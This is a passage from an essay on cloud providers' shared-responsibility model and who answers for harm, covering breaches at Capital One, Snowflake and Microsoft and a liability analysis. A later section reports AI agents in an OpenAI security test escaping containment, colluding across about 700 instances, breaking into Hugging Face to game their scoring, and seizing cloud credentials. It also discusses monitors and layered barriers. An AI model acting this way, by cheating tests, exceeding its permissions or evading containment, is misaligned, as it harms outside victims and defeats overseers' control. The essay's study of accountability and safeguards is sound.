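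Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Can’t Avoid Consumer Claims From Capital One Cloud Hack* (2020) reports that in September 2020 the court refused to dismiss most of the case against Amazon, despite its "indirect relationship" with the bank's customers. But the parties settled while Amazon's request for judgment without a trial was still pending, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2022), so no court decided whether Amazon should have changed the design sooner.

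Defenders of the model can point out that AWS improved its service even though the bank paid. AWS had a reputation to protect, and at the time it was competing for a $10 billion Pentagon contract. Reputation is a good incentive to prevent harm when buyers fear being harmed themselves. A bank choosing a cloud company cares a great deal about whether thieves can reach its data, but has much less reason to ask how carefully the company checks its other customers.

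### Snowflake's optional second factor

Snowflake runs a platform on which companies store and analyse data. Between April and June 2024, thieves stole data from as many as 165 of its corporate customers, including AT&T and Ticketmaster. Lawsuits allege that the thefts exposed the data of more than 500 million people, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana's *Snowflake, Data Security Breach Litigation*.

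The security firm Mandiant found that the thieves had logged in with customers' own passwords, which malicious software had collected from computers Snowflake didn't own (SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks*). CyberScoop reported that some of the passwords were several years old. A second login factor, such as a code from a phone, would have made a stolen password useless on its own, but Snowflake let customers decide whether to require one.

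Passwords are the customer's responsibility under any version of the model, and each customer could have protected itself cheaply. Yet many organisations, some with large security departments, failed to do so. Snowflake could have prevented all these failures by changing one rule. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested that the law should look for the party best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. Only Snowflake could see how many of its customers were relying on passwords alone.

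Snowflake changed the rule slowly. It made the second factor the default for people using accounts created from October 2024, and promised to block password-only sign-ins by November 2025. According to *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins*, Snowflake postponed the last stage to August–October 2026, partly because customers had complained that the timetable was too complicated. Their complaints show that a safer default also burdens customers.

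So far the known payments have come mainly from Snowflake's customers. Advance Auto Parts, a retailer, settled for $10 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana's *Amended Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Unopposed Motion for Preliminary Approval*. AT&T is paying $177 million for this breach and another; Kite (2026), in *Millions of AT&T customers to receive payouts*, reported the court's final approval in October. In December 2025 the people suing Advance Auto Parts permanently gave up their claims against Snowflake. Snowflake failed to get other claims against it dismissed, including negligence claims by parents and students in Los Angeles whose school district had used the platform (Bloomberg Law, *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs*, 2025).

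The plaintiffs also allege that Snowflake works under a "shared responsibility" model and is therefore "jointly responsible with its corporate clients" for protecting the data. They take the phrase to mean that each party is responsible for all of that protection, whereas providers use it to divide the work between themselves and their customers.

### Microsoft's stolen key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read email that 22 organisations and more than 500 people kept on Microsoft's cloud. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

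This time the failure was in the provider's share of the work. The hackers had obtained a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems use to confirm a user's identity. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but it had stopped replacing such keys by hand after an outage and hadn't finished automating the work. A separate flaw let the key, which was meant for personal accounts, open business accounts too. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of US officials and industry experts, called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Other large providers already had controls that Microsoft lacked. When the review ended, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key.

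No customer could have replaced the key, so the model was right to give this task to Microsoft, but Microsoft failed to do it. Microsoft also failed to notice the intrusion, which the State Department discovered. The department detected odd activity in its mail systems on 15 June 2023, and the next day it received several warnings from an alert its staff had built using a log of who had opened which mailbox. It could see that log only because it had bought a more expensive licence. Microsoft was charging extra for information that customers needed to detect Microsoft's own failures, even though a record that protects every customer is the kind of safeguard a provider can supply more cheaply than anyone else.

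The board wanted all providers to include such logs at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months. It also urged them to "take accountability for the security outcomes of their customers". Taking on that accountability would be a considerable change from securing one layer and leaving the rest to the customer.

| Incident | Number affected | What went wrong | Who paid | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
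| Capital One, 2019 | 106 million people | The bank misconfigured a firewall, and AWS's design let the intruder exploit the mistake | Capital One: an $80 million fine and a $190 million settlement | AWS built a safer credential service and planned to make it the default on new machine types from mid-2024 |
| Microsoft, 2023 | 22 organisations and over 500 people | Microsoft kept an old key in service and failed to limit what it could open | The board had no power to fine anyone | Microsoft stopped charging extra for detailed logs |
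| Snowflake's customers, 2024 | Up to 165 organisations and allegedly over 500 million people | Thieves used stolen passwords, and the second factor was optional | Advance Auto Parts: $10 million. AT&T: part of $177 million | Snowflake made the second factor compulsory in stages, ending in October 2026 |

The model is reasonably good at assigning each task to the party that controls the component. It works less well when both parties could prevent the same loss, as in the thefts from Capital One and from Snowflake's customers. In both cases the customer could have corrected its own mistake, and the provider could have made that mistake harmless for everyone. The model assigns the firewall or the password to the customer, but it doesn't specify how far the provider should limit the damage a customer's error can do.

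### Shared fate and risks that customers keep

Google is trying to fix this with "shared fate", in which, as Raconteur describes it, provider and customer work together towards a result that benefits both, instead of each looking after only its own layer. The same article questions comparing a cloud to a public utility. An electricity company has little influence over what people plug in, but cloud companies also sell the products that largely determine how customers use their machines.

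Providers have good reason to choose safe defaults, but "shared fate" is an overstated name for Google's arrangement. Two parties share a fate only if one suffers when the other does. Google's contract limits what it owes a customer and requires the customer to cover many claims by outsiders. If a customer caused a disaster, the provider would be embarrassed and lose some business, while the customer might have to shut down.

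The Australian government's *Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (October 2025) tells executives that "you can't outsource risk", because an organisation that loses its data will suffer the consequences whatever its provider was supposed to do. It advises customers to choose services that minimise their own duties and maximise the provider's, so that they benefit from the provider's greater resources, knowledge and control. A companion page, *Is a misunderstanding of shared responsibility leaving gaps in your cloud security?* (2025), warns that gaps open when each party assumes the other is doing a task.

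This is sensible advice about a customer's own data. The customer bears any loss, so it has a reason to choose a careful provider and do its own share of the work. But in a catastrophe, most of the loss falls on outsiders. A small company can easily outsource that risk to the victims, because it can't pay for the damage.

### A customer that can't pay

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this situation in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A party is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. A court can take no more than the party owns, so the party has no financial reason to care about harm beyond that amount. It will spend too little on safety and have little reason to insure against claims it could never pay.

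This example and its figures are invented. A firm with $20 million in assets wants to run software agents that have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of harm to outsiders. For $1 million, it could isolate the agents well enough to cut the chance to 1 in 10,000. For $100,000, the provider could check the firm's plans, which would halve whatever chance remained.

The expected harm is the amount of harm multiplied by its chance. With no precautions it is:

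$10 billion × 1/1,000 = $10 million

| Precautions | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Cost of precautions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |
| Provider's check only | 1 in 2,000 | $5 million | $100,000 | $5.1 million |
| Firm's isolation only | 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| Both | 1 in 20,000 | $500,000 | $1.1 million | $1.6 million |

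If only one party could act, it should be the firm, because its $1 million precaution prevents $9 million in expected harm. This supports the view that the customer is the better party to answer for use. But once the firm has acted, the provider's $100,000 check prevents a further $500,000 in expected harm, so the cheapest arrangement includes both, which a search for a single cheapest avoider would miss.

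The firm, however, can lose only $20 million, so its expected loss is $20,000 without the isolation and $2,000 with it. It would spend $1 million to save $18,000. A rule that freed careful firms from liability altogether would hardly help, since it would raise the saving only to $20,000. On financial grounds alone, the isolation would be worth buying only for a firm with more than about $1.1 billion to lose.

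A provider can reasonably leave a precaution to a customer only if the customer is willing to take it, and this firm has almost no financial reason to. Its managers may still take it out of conscience or fear of prison. If they don't, the provider's check prevents more expected loss, because halving a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster saves $5 million instead of $500,000. Providers therefore have the strongest reason to check customers who are least able to pay for a disaster.

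But the provider gains nothing financially from its check if victims can't sue it. If the law made it pay whatever the firm couldn't, it would face an expected loss of nearly $10 million if nobody took precautions. If the firm was renting a thousand chips for $7.1 million, that loss would exceed the rent, and the provider would be foolish to accept the order without proof that the agents were isolated. It would even gain by paying for the isolation itself. Making the solvent party liable can therefore produce both precautions without a regulator having to specify either.

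Providers would object that such a rule makes them insure everybody, and that they would raise prices or turn away young companies, most of which are harmless. The objection has some force, because the provider must choose carefully which customers to check. If the check costs $100,000 and saves $500,000 when a customer poses this risk, it pays for itself only if at least one in five of the customers checked poses it. Checking everyone who rents a virtual machine would cost far more than it saved.

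The check also has to work. An ordinary check of the respectable firm whose agents shut down the electricity grid would not have revealed a mistake in its settings, but asking for evidence that someone had tested the isolation might have. In the example, once the firm had acted, a check that removed only a tenth of the remaining chance of loss would just break even.

Liability has limits even for a very rich provider. If each life is valued at $10 million, a round figure close to those American regulators use, a virus that killed a million people would cause $10 trillion of harm, more than any company could pay. Shavell argued in 1984 that an inability to pay for the full harm is one of the conditions under which safety rules enforced beforehand work better than lawsuits afterwards.

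This reasoning doesn't apply to the people designing the virus, who want the harm and won't take any precaution against it. Among the other parties, the provider may well be the cheapest cost avoider, unless the police already know about the group.

### Why nuclear law protects suppliers

The strongest counterexample is nuclear power. Nuclear law places liability for accidents on the company that operates the plant and protects its suppliers, an arrangement lawyers call channelling. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, victims can generally claim only from the operator, even if a supplier's defective part caused the accident. The rule applies even though an accident can cause enormous harm and the suppliers are rich and know a great deal about the dangers. If such a rule is acceptable for reactors, cloud providers can argue that it is acceptable for rented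 computing power too.

Channelling has several advantages. Victims know whom to sue without having to work out which of several hundred companies made the part that failed. One party buys insurance for the whole risk, which is cheaper than having every supplier insure against the same accident. Some suppliers would also refuse to sell without it. Foreign reactor companies were reluctant to build in India after it passed a law in 2010 that let operators recover money from the makers of defective equipment.

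In return, victims don't have to prove negligence, because the operator is liable even if it took every reasonable care. The operator must also carry insurance or another financial guarantee. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 protects suppliers by extending the operator's cover to them. Each large reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance, and if that runs out, all the operators contribute to a common pool, which brings the total to about $16 billion. That would cover the $10 billion harm in the example, whereas the firm's $20 million would cover 0.2 percent of it.

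Many countries back nuclear operators with public money. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the Tokyo Electric Power Company owed far more than the 120 billion yen of cover that Japanese law required for the plant. The government set up a body to finance the payments, which have since exceeded ten trillion yen. When people sued the reactor makers General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, a Tokyo court dismissed the claims in 2016 because the law placed liability on the operator alone. Victims still received large sums, which the operator could not have paid without the state.

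Licensing addresses the weak incentives that remain. Nobody can run a reactor without a government licence, and inspectors can shut it down. Inspectors also examine the design and important components, so a supplier who pays no damages still has to satisfy them that its work is safe.

Cloud contracts are private agreements, not statutes, and have none of these supports. The standard AWS and Google terms don't require customers to insure against harm to outsiders, no public fund would compensate people harmed by a workload, and anyone with the money can rent chips without a licence. The contracts also can't prevent outsiders from bringing claims against the provider. They only oblige the customer to reimburse the provider, and in the example that reimbursement is worth at most $20 million.

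Compulsory insurance would do the most to change the firm's behaviour. An insurer covering the full $10 billion would need a premium of at least $10 million if the agents weren't isolated, but only about $1 million if they were. Spending $1 million on isolation would then save the firm $9 million in premiums, giving it the incentive it lacked. But finding an insurer would be difficult. Reactors are few and their owners have decades of accident records, whereas nobody has comparable figures for software agents, and an insurer is unlikely to cover deliberate mass murder at any price.

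A legislature that wanted to channel all liability for rented computing power to one party also wouldn't have to choose the customer. Nuclear law places liability on the operator because the operator runs the plant, holds the licence and can carry the insurance. In a cloud, the customer decides what to run, but the provider runs the machines, is easy to find and has far more money. Making the provider liable, with a right to recover from careless customers, would follow the nuclear model at least as closely as making the customer liable.

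### Efficient incentives and blame

The cheapest cost avoider may have done nothing wrong. If people living near a laboratory could protect themselves from a virus with $20 masks, while the laboratory would have to spend millions on new filters, the masks might be the cheaper precaution. But nobody would blame the residents for not buying them if the laboratory carelessly released the virus. Calabresi treated justice as a separate requirement that any system of accident law must meet, however much money the system saves.

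A weak incentive does not excuse anyone either. The firm that declines to spend $1 million on isolating its agents may be making a sound financial decision, since isolation would save it only $18,000. But it is also choosing to expose strangers to $9 million of expected harm because they, not its shareholders, would bear nearly all of it, which makes the decision morally worse. A provider that skips a $100,000 check because no court would make it pay reasons the same way, though it is less to blame if it knows less about the danger.

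The provider's duty depends on what it knew or should have known about the firm, and on what a check would have cost. In the example, the provider's check saves $500,000 and the firm's precaution saves $9 million, but this doesn't mean the provider has one-eighteenth as much moral responsibility as the firm. Those figures measure how much each precaution helps once the other party has acted as described. If the firm does nothing, the check is worth ten times as much, but that doesn't make the provider ten times as morally responsible.

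The same distinction applies to a law that exempts one party from paying damages. Society may have good reasons to exempt the maker of a reactor valve, such as getting reactors built and victims compensated. But if the company knowingly shipped a cracked valve, people living near the plant would still be right to blame the company.

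## Who answers when the provider supplies the model or a software agent acts on its own

Under the shared-responsibility model, a cloud provider is like a landlord who supplies a sound building but has little say in what tenants do there. The comparison fits less well now that providers also supply AI models that do much of the customer's work. It also assumes that customers decide what happens on the machines they rent, but they now run software agents that sometimes do things nobody decided on.

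### From bare chips to the provider's own model

The provider's part in the customer's work grows with each row of this table.

| Service | What the provider controls | What it can see | What it has chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare chips | The hardware and the power to switch it off | Who pays, how many chips they use and roughly what type of job they run | To accept the order |
| A training cluster built for one customer | The hardware and the cluster's design | Also the customer's plans, as far as joint engineering reveals them | This particular customer |
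| Another company's model, hosted by the provider | The running model and the filters around it | Potentially every request and answer | Which models to offer, to whom and with what filters |
| The provider's own model | All of this and the model's training | Also the results of its own safety tests | What to train the model to do and to refuse |

The comparison with a landlord works fairly well for bare chips, because the provider can't normally see the customer's code or data. Building a cluster for one customer doesn't change that, but the provider's engineers who spend months planning it with the customer will know roughly what the customer intends to train on it. Microsoft's engineers similarly knew something about Unit 8200's plans after helping to build its separate area in Azure.

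A managed model service, in which customers send requests to a ready-made model, changes the provider's role much more. Suppose the group posing as a drug-discovery company wants help with its virus. If it rents eight chips and runs a model it has downloaded, AWS sees two days of ordinary computing. If it uses a model that AWS hosts, AWS's machines receive its questions and produce the answers. That makes AWS less like a landlord than a laboratory that makes compounds to order. The customer is responsible for what it does with the compound, but the laboratory can find out what it is making.

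This comparison is a little unfair to AWS, since its staff don't read every request, and an honest vaccine maker might ask the same questions as the group. But software can screen requests. Civil-liberties groups complained that AWS could only refuse service to a whole site or account. A model service can refuse one question and leave the account open. Wrongly refusing a biologist's question does less damage than wrongly cutting a company off from its computers, so it is reasonable to expect more screening on a model service than on rented machines.

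When a provider hosts another company's model, the developer decides what the model will refuse, and the provider decides whether to offer it and which filters to add. A provider that sells its own model makes all these decisions. If its tests showed that the model could help design a virus, and it sold the model without a filter, it couldn't claim that somebody else had built the dangerous part.

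A group refused by a provider's model service can download a model and go back to renting bare chips, where the provider sees least of what customers do. Even a provider that screens its model service carefully therefore has reason to check who rents its chips.

### Microsoft's and AWS's versions for AI

Microsoft's version of the shared-responsibility model for AI divides an AI system into three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use the application. As with other cloud services, how responsibility is split between provider and customer depends on the type of service. A customer that builds its own model on Azure must secure the model, the data and the applications, according to a Microsoft e-book. A customer that uses a finished assistant such as Copilot mainly has to train its users, control access and look after its data.

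Microsoft says that the platform layer needs a safety system to filter harmful requests and answers, and that it has built such systems into its hosted models and finished AI products. This gives the provider of a hosted model some responsibility for what customers ask its machines to produce, which the original division did not. A customer who rents bare machines and builds its own model must still supply its own safety system.

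Microsoft calls guardrails "critical to protecting people, data, and business assets", and "people" could include outsiders whom the system might harm. But the risks it lists for an organisation that leaves gaps in its security all concern the organisation itself, such as failing to protect its assets or to restore its operations after an attack. Microsoft also says that security responsibilities generally belong to "whoever performs the tasks". This principle doesn't assign responsibility for a task that nobody performs, like the one in the empty row of the thousand-chip table.

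Microsoft advises customers to start with finished products, and says only organisations with deep expertise, including in ethics, should build their own models. The advice is sensible, but Microsoft can see least of the work done by the customers most likely to ignore it.

AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* deals with software agents. It sorts them into four scopes, which AWS illustrates with a meeting scheduler:

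1. The agent looks for free times but can't book anything.
2. It proposes a time, and a person must approve before it sends invitations.
3. A person asks it to book a meeting, and it does so without further approval.
4. It notices in someone's notes that a meeting is needed, and arranges one without being asked.

The agents that shut down the electricity grid would probably fall into the third scope, because the firm started the test and then let them work. For such agents, AWS recommends continuous monitoring and an effective shut-off switch. AWS also gives guidance on matters such as identity, memory and record keeping, and repeatedly tells "organizations", mainly meaning its customers, what they must do. The guidance doesn't discuss harm to outsiders or suggest that AWS should have its own switch.

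AWS explains on its security blog that these controls must sit outside the agent because a language model can be told to respect limits but "has no reliable mechanism to enforce them". This sound engineering advice also weakens the case for holding only the customer responsible for use. That case assumes that the customer decides what the machines do, but AWS is warning customers that their instructions may not control what an agent does.

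### Watching for misuse of hosted models

The idea that providers should monitor how customers use hosted models predates today's chatbots. In *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*, Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020) discussed services that recognised faces, translated text or transcribed speech. They noted that providers charged for each request and so already kept some record of what customers did. Software could collect these records and compare them with signs of misuse. For example, a customer sending face-recognition requests at a very high rate might be watching a whole population.

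A few crude limits already existed. Microsoft restricted how fast customers could send requests to its face service, and Amazon capped detection at 100 faces per picture. Javadi and colleagues wanted a more general approach, but stressed that a pattern of use could show only that a case deserved a closer look.

They expected providers to have mixed feelings about monitoring. It would protect a provider's reputation and help it enforce its terms, but customers might object, and the provider might become liable for what it found. They still thought providers of ready-made models should do more than infrastructure providers, because model providers profit from the service and play "a more direct role" in what the customer's application does.

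Counting requests is suited to detecting mass surveillance, which needs a great many requests, but it would be a poor way to find someone designing a virus, who might need only a few good answers. Current safeguards examine content instead. Microsoft's safety systems filter requests and answers, and AWS may run automated abuse detection on Bedrock. OpenAI says it tries to block dangerous hacking tasks before they reach its models. For Codex, its coding agent, it also offers a mode in which a second model reviews risky actions before the agent takes them, and either blocks them or asks the user. The 2020 proposal was mainly a way to discover and investigate misuse, whereas these filters can stop it as it happens.

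### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and had tried to seal the test off from the internet. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

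OpenAI had not asked for any of this. The test's designers had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and those agents looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. In their recorded reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined in to help the other agents cheat.

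METR is a good source on what the agents did. It read about 1,300 full transcripts, with a lot of help from AI, and took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. It didn't examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate, so the best evidence on that is what OpenAI has admitted.

OpenAI had several warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity, which staff traced to an earlier run of the same test, but they advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system. They shut the system down, made repairs and resumed testing two days later. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI didn't connect it with its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack.

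If customers are responsible for what runs on the machines they rent, then OpenAI is responsible for its agents, which seems right. It trained them, removed safeguards, set the test and carried on after a warning. OpenAI didn't intend the attack, but that doesn't excuse the company, just as a lack of intent wouldn't excuse the owner of an escaped tiger.

The same rule has a much stranger result for another customer. The agents launched part of the attack from someone else's application on Modal, a company that rents out computing power. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the application was connected with CyberGym, the project behind the test OpenAI was using. Its operators had left it open to anyone on the internet. Under terms like AWS's, which make customers responsible even for activity they didn't authorise, the operators could have to answer to their provider for what OpenAI's agents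 did. It is fair to criticise their carelessness, but they had no part in the decision to run the agents.

Modal's response largely followed the shared-responsibility model. The company said that nobody had compromised its platform, that the exposed application was the customer's own, and that it supplies controls for locking such applications down. This is a fairly strong defence, because Modal doesn't expose customers' applications in this way unless they choose it, whereas Snowflake left its second login factor optional. But the statement is about whether Modal kept its own systems secure, and doesn't cover whether Modal could have noticed that its machines were helping to attack somebody else.

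GovInsider's *What the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach means for governments* states the outsider's complaint that Hugging Face "did not agree to be part of an evaluation". Hugging Face also had not agreed to how Modal and its customer divided their duties.

### What the hosts could have seen or stopped

OpenAI says some of the systems its agents reached were in its "public cloud environment", but doesn't name the company that hosted them. The programmer Simon Willison, writing about a talk OpenAI gave on the incident, mentions Azure Key Vault, a Microsoft service for storing passwords and other secrets. This suggests but doesn't prove that Microsoft hosted at least part of the system.

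The host, whoever it was, would have struggled to recognise the danger from outside, because odd network traffic is normal in a hacking test. OpenAI's staff knew the test's purpose and still decided on 27 June to let it run, so a host with less information would probably have done no better.

The cloud provider might have had a better chance of noticing misuse on 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. That day, agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's cloud services and used them to make changes that could have exposed internal systems to the internet. Requests for such changes normally pass through the provider's management system, which can record them. But they would have looked like requests from OpenAI, because an agent with a customer's credentials can give orders in the customer's name. The shared-responsibility model provides no way to distinguish a customer's decisions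 from actions its software takes with its credentials.

A host could deal with part of this problem without understanding the workload. Before a risky test, it could ask the customer which networks the agents need to reach, block all the others itself, and lift the block only when a named person at the customer confirms the change. This would have protected the electricity grid if the firm had given the right list. Suppose, with invented figures, that the customer's barrier fails in 1 test in 100 and the host's in 1 in 10. If the failures are independent, both fail in:

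1/100 × 1/10 = 1 test in 1,000

If agents could open both barriers with the same stolen password, the host's barrier would add almost nothing, and the chance would go back to about 1 in 100. OpenAI similarly concluded that a company needs several controls that don't depend on one another. A barrier run by another company is a good candidate, because the customer's own mistakes are less likely to open it.

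A provider that also supplies the model can see much more. After the incident, OpenAI ran its Codex reviewing system on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. In another test, the usual safeguards and instructions reduced the likelihood that its models would break into systems outside their task by more than 99%. These were OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, and it already knew what it was looking for. Even so, they suggest that a provider has a real chance to stop a customer's agents if they use a hosted model with its safeguards on. Before switching those safeguards off at a customer's request, a provider should find out where the agents will run.

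### Whom California sued

California sued over the incident on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants, but no company that supplied computing power. It also lists "Does 1–100", placeholders that let the state add defendants later, but it refers to all the defendants together as "OpenAI".

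The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These accusations concern OpenAI's decisions, so the state had no obvious reason to name OpenAI's host. But leaving the host out doesn't clear it, since no court has considered what the host knew.

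Advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a separate case that month (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Google also runs a large cloud business, but the groups are suing it as an AI developer, and they aren't suing Amazon or Microsoft. Both cases therefore fit the view that whoever runs an agent answers for it.

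OpenAI replied that California's case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). This is a weak defence, because a common danger still calls for precautions. And if every leading developer has trouble controlling its agents, the cloud providers that host those developers can no longer say that such an accident was unforeseeable.

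### Conduct that nobody intended

On one view, a customer who chooses to run a software agent answers fully for what it does. An advantage of this view is that customers cannot blame the software when an agent exceeds its instructions, so they have more reason to test agents before using them. An agent's decision also does not relieve the customer of responsibility in the way another person's free choice might, because the customer started the agent, and the agent itself cannot be sued or punished.

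But a party can be fully responsible without being the only one responsible, as the case of the two assassins showed. On this reading, OpenAI can't pass its blame to its host, but the host may also have been to blame.

On the other reading, everyone who can halt a workload owes more care when it is unpredictable. A landlord who knows that a tenant keeps a tiger has to consider whether it could escape, which would not be a concern with dynamite. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) similarly argues that, with agents, knowing who secures which layer is no longer enough, and that companies must also settle who can stop an agent, who can prove what happened and who pays.

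This reading goes too far if it covers everyone. The electricity company could also have halted OpenAI's test, but it had no reason to know the test was happening, and giving every supplier a duty would bring back the problem of many hands. A host that stopped every odd-looking run would also interrupt much useful security research.

A narrower version is more convincing. A provider that knows a customer is running powerful agents with their safeguards off should make sure that it can stop the agents quickly, that they can't disable the means of stopping them, and that somebody answers when a victim calls. The provider can do all this without reading the customer's data or predicting what the agents will do. These measures cost little compared with the price of a large cluster, and they are most useful when the customer has lost control or hasn't yet noticed a problem. A provider that rents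 a few chips to a stranger and doesn't know that agents are running on them owes much less.

The provider is least able to shift the blame when the agent is its own product. AWS sells AWS Security Agent, which attacks a customer's systems to find weaknesses. Suppose the firm that shut down the grid had used a service like this instead of its own agents. If the firm had listed the grid's systems as a target by mistake, the error would be the firm's, though AWS should have checked that the firm owned what it wanted to attack. If the list was correct and the agents went beyond it, AWS would be in the position of Buick, which sold a car with a bad wheel. AWS includes this service's models and agents in the part of the cloud it must protect, but the people who depend on the grid would need protection from those agents.
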